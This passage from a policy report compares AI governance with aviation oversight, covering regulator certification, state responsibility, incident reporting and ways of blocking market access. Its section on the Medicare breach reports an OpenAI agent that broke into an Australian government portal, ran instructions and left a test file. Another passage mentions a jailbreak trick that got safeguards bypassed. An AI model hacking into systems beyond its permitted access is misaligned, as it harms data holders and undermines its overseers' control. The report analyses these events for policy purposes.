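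The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for it, also leads the EU's policy of "tech sovereignty", which includes investment in European AI infrastructure. Most frontier developers the office supervises are American, so it may find it easier to be strict with them than with a leading European company. But pressure from the US government, which objects to European fines on American technology companies, makes it harder to be strict with them.

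National authorities in the EU are further behind. The AI Act requires them to be impartial and adequately funded, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. An assessor would also find little enforcement to examine now, because most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, which many of these authorities will enforce, won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

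Britain's institute probably has the strongest public testing team of the four, and its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems. It would do well on staff and tools. But it has no legal mandate, so companies can ignore its findings. The ministry that runs it also signs partnership agreements with companies whose models the institute tests, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

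CAISI has similar limits and a more obvious conflict of interest. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI may still test models honestly, but other governments would hesitate to rely on its judgment of an American model. Its parent department can restrict exports, but that power was not designed for licensing safe models. Policy can also change quickly, as it did when President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

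China's Cyberspace Administration has the longest record of deciding which AI services the public may use. It had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025 and has registered many more since. It has also added rules on human-like chatbots, AI agents and the labelling of AI content. A company can still develop a dangerous model for internal use without registering it. The agency would fail most tests of independence, because the Communist Party directs it and also sets the country's industrial strategy. A foreign assessor would struggle to learn how often officials had overruled the agency's experts.

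### What wider surveys have found

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* looked at twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, which excluded the United States and China. It covered four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only the EU had binding general AI law in all four. South Korea was the only other jurisdiction to impose a binding testing duty on the companies that build models.

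Governments have so far been more willing to fund tests than to give testers the power to stop anything. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six were in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or similar body, but only the EU AI Office could act on what it found.

The EU did well partly because the researchers took many of their categories from the AI Act, as they acknowledge. They also recorded legal powers but not the staff or money available to use them. As in Orsia, companies can face pressure to comply even without binding law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

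The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. Its index, published in November, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators in six groups, which range from institutions and testing to incident response. Researchers break the indicators into 130 factual questions, such as whether a regulator has ever suspended an AI product, and then place each country in one of five tiers for each indicator. For questions about implementation, they require evidence of an inspection, exercise or penalty, and don't count the adoption of a rule.

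Sixteen of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting and updating standards. Only seven did so for resources and the capacity to implement policy, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. To reach the highest tier for resources, a country needs mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI, dedicated funding, a published inspection and proof that officials acted on its recommendations.

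The index has no total score or ranking, which avoids the problem with Orsia and Velmark. Because it relies on public information, a capable but secretive regulator would do badly. None of the questions tests whether a minister can dismiss or overrule the regulator. Many of the contributors come from Chinese institutions and companies, so an international body would want a more balanced group, as well as access to confidential files.

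Prabhakar and colleagues score a country's policies as written and explicitly don't estimate how well it enforces them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) combines policy, civil society and other conditions into one score per country, with a penalty for the use of unacceptable AI systems. A single score may help campaigners compare governments, but it would be a poor basis for banning a country's products.

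### Certifying without a settled standard

India can trust Irish certificates partly because both countries accept ICAO's standards for an airworthy aircraft. There is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier AI model must be. An assessor could therefore find that a regulator has skilled staff, a firm law and a perfect enforcement record, and still not know whether it was enforcing the right safety standards.

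Aviation has the same difficulty with its own AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that authorities certify the most critical conventional aircraft software only if the developer can trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works. A neural network can't meet this condition, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can match a weight to a requirement. Some models also give different answers to the same input. A European standard for AI in aircraft was still in development in 2026. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for documents that govern AI, but his account of this problem draws on work for European aviation regulators.

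*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found 16 kinds of test in the AI rules it examined, but the rules usually did not indicate what counted as passing. The EU has no official technical standard for general-purpose models. It has a detailed code of practice, but signing is voluntary and does not give developers a legal presumption that they comply. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model can get different results depending on the benchmark and the tester.

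The IAIO would certify regulators, not models, so an assessor would not need to know the ideal danger threshold. The assessor can check whether a regulator set its threshold before seeing the test results, ran the tests itself and acted on the results. But two careful regulators could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a third country would have no common standard for choosing between them.

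Regulators could also ask developers for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator's staff would try to find flaws in it. Zietsman describes two aviation practices that would help. Someone other than the person who produced the evidence must be able to confirm it, and approval for a software tool lapses when the tool changes in a way that could affect its results. Safety cases suit a field in which the best tests change every year, but they demand far more of the regulator's staff than a checklist does, and small countries would struggle to judge them.

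Exact pass marks are possible too, and China already has some. A 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. At least 90 per cent of a sample of its other answers must be acceptable. Any country could check those numbers, but they mostly concern forbidden content, including political content, and foreign governments would learn little from them about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. An international body that wanted precise standards quickly might make the same mistake of choosing whatever was easiest to count.

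AI standards should begin with the few requirements that experts already broadly support, such as protecting model weights from theft, reporting serious incidents, and testing whether a model gives an amateur real help with biological weapons. ICAO adopted its first annex, on crew licensing, in 1948 and has added to and amended its standards ever since. An early AI certificate could assure other governments that a regulator had examined a model and had the power to stop it, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether the model was safe enough to let in.

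## Which state answers for an AI system

A competent and independent regulator can still fail to oversee an AI model because it thinks another country is responsible. A company may train a model in one country and run it on servers in another, while a customer in a third country builds it into a product sold everywhere. Leased aircraft caused similar confusion, and aviation dealt with it by naming each state's role and making one state responsible by default.

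### Five roles and a default

ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the current edition of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, defines five roles:

1. The state of design has jurisdiction over the organisation that designed the aircraft type.
2. The state of manufacture has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly.
3. The state of registry has the aircraft on its register.
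4. The state of the operator is where the airline has its principal place of business.
5. The state of occurrence is where an accident or incident happens.

On the flight from Nairobi to Mumbai, the United States is the state of design and the state of manufacture, Ireland is the state of registry and Kenya is the state of the operator. India becomes the state of occurrence if there is an accident or incident on the runway in Mumbai.

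Every lawful international flight has a supervising state because an aircraft must have exactly one nationality, and the state of registry keeps its duties unless it transfers them.

ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) added Article 83 bis to the convention. When an airline leases a foreign aircraft, the article allows the state of registry to transfer duties to the state of the operator by agreement. The agreement can cover only the rules of the air, aircraft radio, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences. If a Kenyan airline leases an Irish-registered aircraft and Ireland transfers a duty to Kenya, Ireland is no longer responsible for that duty. The transfer takes effect for a third country, such as India, only once ICAO has registered and published the agreement or Ireland or Kenya has told India about it directly.

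The amendment needed 98 ratifications and didn't come into force until 1997. Even now, according to ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015), duties stay with the state of registry unless a specific agreement clearly reassigns them. If Ireland and Kenya never finish their negotiations, Ireland remains responsible. ICAO has no legal authority to review the substance of these agreements, so Ireland must judge for itself whether Kenya can do the work.

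Vaugeois (2026), in *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*, counts 182 states that have accepted the article. He writes that the state of registry keeps some duties, including monitoring the other state's oversight. The aircraft must carry a certified summary of the agreement, so that an inspector abroad can see which authority to call.

### When the responsible state can't or won't do the work

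The default makes some state responsible but doesn't guarantee that the state will act. ICAO's *Flags of Convenience* (2009) distinguishes owners who register aircraft abroad for tax reasons from those who do so to escape oversight. By then, ICAO had required airlines to carry a certified copy of their operating certificate, as its 2005 study had suggested. It had also required states to run inspection programmes for foreign airlines. ICAO concluded that its measures had reduced the threat but gave no figures.

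Shared supervision also depends on the two states continuing to work together. Bermuda had an Article 83 bis agreement with Russia, and its register included more than 700 Russian-operated aircraft, according to the Government of Bermuda's *Impact of the Sanction Regime against Russia* (2022). That number presumably includes aircraft that Russian companies owned as well as those they leased from abroad. Bermuda evidently still answered for the aircraft's airworthiness, because it suspended their certificates in March 2022, with the suspension taking effect on landing for those already in the air.

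On 18 March, ICAO (2022) warned member states that aircraft with suspended certificates might be flying abroad, and reminded them of their duty to check foreign airlines. Other governments at least knew which authority could no longer oversee the aircraft, and could look for the planes at their own airports.

### Who investigates a crash

The state where an accident occurs must open an investigation, though it may delegate the work to another state. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each send a representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. A state whose citizens died may send an expert, who has narrower rights.

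Annex 13 requires the investigating body to be independent of the aviation authority, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the crash. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so it must be separate from any proceedings about blame. Before publishing the final report, the investigators send a draft to the other states involved, which normally have 30 days to comment. If the investigators don't adopt a state's comments, that state can have them attached to the report.

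If a government does nothing, another of the states involved can ask to take over the investigation, starting with the state of registry. If it gets no answer within 30 days, it should go ahead. But that state has no automatic right to visit the site or collect the wreckage, so it may have little to investigate.

### Matching roles for AI

AI has rough equivalents for most of these roles. They give states very different views of a model and very different powers over it.

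| State where... | Nearest aviation role | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model is trained | Manufacture | Chips, power use and the data centre's customers, but seldom what the model can do | The data centre must keep records or stop a training run |
| the developer is based | Design | Test results, training records, internal incident reports and release decisions | The developer must fix the model, delay its release or hand over evidence |
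| the model is hosted | None | Servers, customer records and any logs the host can read | The host must preserve logs or switch off servers |
| a company builds it into a product | Operator | The product's instructions, safeguards and customer complaints | The company must change the product or stop selling it |
| people use it or suffer harm | Occurrence | Victims, local users and the harm itself | Local users and sellers must cooperate, as must foreign companies with staff or assets there |

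AI has no state of registry, because a model has no nationality. The state that hosts the model is a poor substitute. An aircraft keeps the same registration throughout a flight, but a developer can run copies of a model in ten countries at once and move them between data centres in hours.

The developer's home state would be a better default, because it can see the most of the developer's work and has the most power over the developer. That state would answer for a model except for any duty it had transferred in a published agreement. Governments could keep a public register of models and agreements, similar to ICAO's searchable database of aviation agreements.

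There are two objections to making the home state answer for an AI system. First, a developer could set up its headquarters in a country with no serious regulator, the equivalent of a flag of convenience in shipping. Defining home as the place where the company's managers and main research staff work would make this harder, because those people are harder to move than a registered office. Second, a home state may protect its own company, which is a good reason to let the state where the harm occurs lead the investigation, as in aviation.

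### One faulty product and four states

Suppose a developer in State A trains a model there and runs it on rented servers in State B. A firm in State C builds the model into an assistant that helps pharmacists calculate doses, and sells it to pharmacies in State D. The developer then updates the model, the assistant starts to read pounds as kilograms, and several children in State D fall ill from overdoses. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), for example, gets the dose for a child who weighs 44 kilograms.

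A sensible division of duties would be:

1. Licensing: A approves the model, because the developer's staff and test results are there. C approves the assistant. D can recognise both approvals or test the assistant itself, and B licenses only the data centre.
2. Monitoring: A makes the developer retest the model after each update and warn its business customers. C makes the firm retest the assistant whenever the model changes. B makes the host preserve its logs, or transfers that duty to A by a published agreement.
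3. Incident reporting: Whoever discovers the fault tells their own government at once, and that government tells the other three. If the developer notices the error first, A must warn D even though nobody in D has complained.
4. Investigation: D leads, because the children and the pharmacies are there. A, B and C send experts and supply the exact version of the model, the logs and the assistant's code.
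5. Liability: D's courts decide who pays. The families can claim from the firm in C without proving which company made the mistake, and the firm can then try to recover the money from the developer.

The developer and the firm will probably blame each other. The developer may point out that its terms forbade medical use, and the firm may complain that nobody told it about the update. Giving A and C overlapping monitoring duties means either could have caught the error. Aviation has a similar overlap. When the state of design finds a fault in an aircraft type, it informs the states where such aircraft are registered, and those states make sure the owners fix it.

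D may have nobody who can test a model. It could delegate that part of the investigation to A, but A might want to clear its own developer. A fifth country with a good testing institute would be a safer choice.

The liability rule also follows aviation. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate an international passenger's family for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 even if it was not at fault. It can then claim against the manufacturer. However, courts in a foreign AI firm's home country might not enforce a judgment from a country where it sells, so that country would be wise to make the firm carry insurance first.

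If the developer had its headquarters in a fifth country and only rented a data centre in A, the fifth country would take over most of A's duties. A would still have to make the data centre keep records of the training run.

### The same states and an unknown user

Suppose the developer in A publishes the model's weights. Someone using a false name downloads them, removes the safeguards with a little extra training and posts the altered model on a sharing platform in C. The same person runs it on a rented server in B to write convincing messages to pensioners in D, who lose their savings.

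A can license only the original release, and must do so before publication because nobody can recall the copies. It could require the developer to test how easily users can remove the safeguards. No company monitors the altered model once it is in use. B can make the server company identify its customer, but this works only if the customer gave a real name. If the fraudster had run the model on a home computer, B would have no server company to ask. C can make the platform take down its copy.

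D would also have to alert A to the fraud, because D's police will probably learn of it before the developer does. If investigators obtain the altered model, they can usually tell which model it came from, because light retraining changes the weights only slightly. They may never find out which model generated the messages if the messages are all they have.

The fraudster is liable, but the pensioners can't sue someone the police can't find. If the developer had skipped obvious tests, a court might hold it responsible. Making developers pay for every misuse would compensate more victims, but it would stop most developers from publishing weights, even for fairly harmless models. A compensation fund, like the ones many countries have for victims of hit-and-run drivers, might be better.

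In this case there is no operator for any state to supervise. An aircraft with no nationality and an unknown pilot would be in a similar position, but it would eventually have to land, and the state where it landed could then detain it.

### How present law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies according to what they do. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. A business that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. The act covers deployers in the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is for use in the EU.

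If State D were France, the developer would be the provider of the model, the firm in C would be the provider of the assistant, and the pharmacies would be deployers. The EU's AI Office would supervise the model and a French authority would supervise the assistant. It would not matter where the developer had trained the model, and the act has no separate role for the company hosting it in B.

A developer outside the EU must usually appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose AI model there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act. This gives the office a contact in the EU, but the developer's staff and computers and most of the evidence may still be abroad.

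Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU and another firm brings the model in as part of a product, that firm takes on the developer's duties. Someone who alters a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, so a fraudster who did this would not count as a provider, and would be unlikely to file the required paperwork in any case.

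A separate EU law covers liability, and member states must apply it to new products from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a victim claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

California puts most of the responsibility on the developer. Its frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report.

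China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to whoever offers a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, so they cover the company running the service even if another company trained the model. They exclude research and internal use that the public has no access to. The EU's act also excludes most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased model. California's law, however, requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

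None of these laws seems to require a government to warn a foreign country that a model has caused harm there.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

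When the state where an incident occurred is unaware of it, Annex 13 requires the state of registry or the state of the operator to notify that state. This applies to serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable, and to any lesser incident that a state decides to investigate. How close the Medicare breach came to serious harm is debatable, but the agent could make a government server carry out instructions and had created a test file on it.

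States must send an aviation notice with a minimum of delay, even if information is missing. After its agent got into a Medicare portal, OpenAI waited to share its findings. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's statement.

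The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. ICAO publishes contact details for national accident investigators so that warnings reach people who know how to handle them.

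Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and at least 29 passed afterwards. A deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident, so even requiring immediate notice might have saved only a month. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring of the agent. OpenAI found it only by going back through billions of test and training runs.

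The investigation also differed from aviation practice. Albanese's own department ran a rapid review with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had breached. The government published 18 recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Annex 13 recommends that an independent investigator publish the established facts within 30 days of a prominent air accident. An independent team could have examined Services Australia's slow response. It could also have examined OpenAI's logs if the United States had been required to help obtain them.

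Australia accepted all the recommendations in November. One is for officials to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no rule and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

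OpenAI would probably obey an Australian law requiring developers to report AI incidents, because it has customers there. A developer with no business in Australia could ignore the law. Australia would then depend on a warning from the developer's own government, which might not know about an incident and would have no duty to tell Australia if it did.

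## Ways to deny market access to AI from uncertified jurisdictions

If a foreign developer ignored an Australian law on reporting incidents, Australia could still try to keep the developer's products out. Aircraft have to land at an airport, but AI can enter a country through websites, app stores, cloud companies, government contracts and files that anyone can copy. A government therefore needs a different measure for each route and someone to enforce it.

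No government appears to have barred a country's AI because that country regulates AI badly. But several governments have blocked AI products for other reasons since 2023, sometimes within days, and those cases give a fair idea of which measures work.

### Bans on sale or use

A ban on sale works best against a company that has staff, assets or paying customers in the country. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission looks at whether the model and its provider comply with the act, regardless of how well the provider's home country regulates AI. A provider from a country with no regulator may therefore sell in the EU if its model complies.

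A provider can withdraw a hosted model from Europe by cutting off its customers there, but with an open-weight model it can take down only its own download page, not the copies that others hold.

China comes closer to a general ban. Its authorities don't appear to have registered any foreign frontier model for public use. In 2025 Apple chose Alibaba to provide AI features on iPhones sold in China, although it used OpenAI's ChatGPT elsewhere. This is a poor precedent for exclusion on safety grounds, because foreign developers would have to accept Chinese censorship to register and Chinese developers benefit when they stay out.

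Governments can also ban the use of AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Inspectors can check for it at banks and hospitals, which already keep records for inspection, but they would rarely notice an employee using a banned chatbot on a personal phone.

### Blocking websites and apps

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

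Many Italians got around Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, or similar tools that hide a user's location. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while Italians' use of these tools rose. The ban probably worked better on people who aren't programmers, because programmers find such tools more easily than most people do.

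The Chinese developer DeepSeek had less to lose in Italy. When the same authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it.

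South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The website and installed copies of the app worked throughout.

Removing an app is quick because it depends mainly on Apple and Google, whose stores serve nearly all smartphones outside China. Removal stops people who would have installed the app on a whim, but anyone more determined can open the website in a browser.

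### Bans on government purchases

Many governments started with their own computers, because they control them. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems in early February 2025, citing security. On 11 February, Virginia became the third American state to do so, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also forbids anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks.

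The US federal government took longer, publishing an order on 20 October 2026 that required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. As Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains, a federal council reviews suspect suppliers and recommends exclusion. The Department of Homeland Security can then act for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services.

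Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's reasons for banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies included that it stores data in China, where the government can demand it, and that its software may contain security flaws. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, pointed out that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. An agency can ask for an exception if it has a compelling justification. China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was stretching the concept of national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

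The order does not apply to most of the market. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Under the general rules published in the Federal Register, such orders bind private firms only as federal contractors or subcontractors. But a software company that wants federal customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek from all its products than to maintain two versions.

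### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies choose which models their business customers can rent. In January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 from their own data centres within about ten days of its release. This kept customers' data out of China, but the model behaved much as before. In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8 per cent. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, but bias probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

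A government could forbid cloud companies to host models from uncertified jurisdictions. Inspectors could quickly check the catalogues of models these companies offer. A customer who rents an empty server and uploads a banned model is harder to catch, because the cloud company would have to search its customers' files. Few businesses would accept such searches, and customers who wanted to evade the ban could encrypt the files or rent a server in another country.

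No country seems to impose this duty on cloud companies for imported models. The United States now makes data centres check their customers, but the aim is to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips.

### Refusing to export chips

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales.

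Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards against remote use. None of them concerns how China supervises AI. Chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff when sent to the United States for testing, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, the official in charge said that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

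Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips had been renting them in other countries. The department closed this large gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule treats remote access to large numbers of advanced chips as an export, so data centres need a licence to serve customers with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres must also look into who owns or controls a customer. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

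The limit is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is close to the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to have a licence. A customer could try to stay below the American limit by renting through several seemingly unrelated companies, so the checks on ownership matter.

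Smuggling is the older way to evade export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The controls have evidently made chips scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply.

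The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass them on. The requirement is partly a judgement on how well those governments police re-exports, and is the closest American chip policy comes to assessing another state's oversight. A country could in principle get off the list by improving its customs controls.

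At the same time, the department repealed the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule had divided countries into close allies, embargoed countries and more than 120 others, and capped chip sales to the last group. It also controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models. The department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Refusing to export models and services

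On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October a Lawfare analysis described the government's growing role in model releases as a de facto licensing system. The order shows how much power a developer's home government has over a hosted model. Italy, by contrast, could block ChatGPT only for people in Italy, who could get around the block with a VPN. But the American order targeted an American company's models and had nothing to do with the quality of a foreign regulator.

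On 16 October 2026, China proposed tighter controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover deploying restricted models on computers abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, the newsletter ChinaTalk reported.

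Developers also refuse customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. Customers can get around such limits with false names, foreign subsidiaries or resellers. In September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models since late 2024 and used them to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

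### Judging the country or the company

Europe's data protection law already contains something like jurisdictional certification. Companies may send personal data freely from the EU to a country if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The Commission examines the country's laws and whether an independent regulator can enforce them effectively. It has approved Japan and South Korea but not China. Companies can still send data to an unapproved country if they provide suitable safeguards themselves, usually in a contract.

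In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would have equivalent protection in China. EU law then required Apple and Google to review the report and decide whether to remove the app. Chinese law and the authorities' access to data were central to the complaint, but it concerned privacy, so an app from a country with excellent AI safety oversight could still be reported on the same grounds.

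What matters to a country that has lost access is how to get it back:

| Measure | What the decision depends on | What would restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | The company's handling of personal data | Changes by the company, which took four weeks |
| South Korea's halt to DeepSeek downloads | The company's handling of personal data | Changes by the company, which took ten weeks |
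| EU power to withdraw a model | The model's and provider's compliance with the AI Act | Changes by the provider |
| US removal of DeepSeek from agencies | Security flaws and the Chinese state's access to data | Probably a change in Chinese law or American policy |
| US chip controls on China | Security and technological rivalry | A licence or a change in American policy |
| EU rules on transfers of personal data | The country's privacy law and regulator | A better law and regulator, or safeguards by the company |

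Thailand and Mexico regained their aviation ratings by fixing problems at their aviation authorities. Only the European data rules give countries a similar way to gain market access by improving their own oversight, and those rules don't cover the dangers the IAIO would exist to reduce.

### Goods made with uncertified AI

Trager and colleagues would extend the ban to goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI. But if a manufacturer used an uncertified model to design car brakes, a customs officer in an IAIO member state could not detect this, even by cutting the brakes open and testing the metal.

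Existing bans on the contents of goods are easier to enforce. From December 2027, a law described in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) bars US agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, though agencies may keep equipment they already have. An inspector who doubts a supplier can open the product and look at the chips.

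US law also presumes that any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments under this law by August 2025. Laboratories can help them by comparing the isotopes in cotton with those typical of a region, but importers have still struggled to trace cotton through several countries. An AI model would be harder to trace than cotton, which comes from a particular field, because an engineer in any country can use a downloaded model without leaving a trace in the product.

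The US order on DeepSeek is the closest precedent for AI, since it extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026) calls tracking these products a major challenge in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a program whose author only asked DeepSeek for help with the code.

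A buyer would have to rely on records, which can prove some things better than others:

- An inventory of the models in a product shows what the seller admits to using. A digital signature proves who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is complete.
- Invoices and access logs show which hosted models a company paid for. A model running on the company's own computers may generate neither.
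- Provenance data attached to an image or video can identify the tool that made it. A screenshot usually removes the data.
- A supplier's attestation gives the buyer somebody to sue if it turns out to be false.

Governments have found even ordinary attestation requirements hard to sustain. An executive order of January 2025 set out a plan to require software suppliers to send the government machine-readable attestations of their security practices, with supporting evidence (Federal Register, 2025). President Trump dropped the plan that June.

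In a long supply chain, at least one supplier will almost certainly misreport its AI use. If a car has parts from 300 suppliers and each has a 99 per cent chance of reporting correctly, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent. The importing state would have to tolerate small errors or turn away nearly every car.

A much narrower ban could work. It might cover products that contain or connect to a model, because inspectors can examine the software and monitor where it sends data. It might also cover a few safety-critical goods, such as medical devices, whose makers already have to document their designs. Extending the ban to everything designed with AI would create a lot of paperwork from which regulators would learn very little.

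### Recognising a copied model

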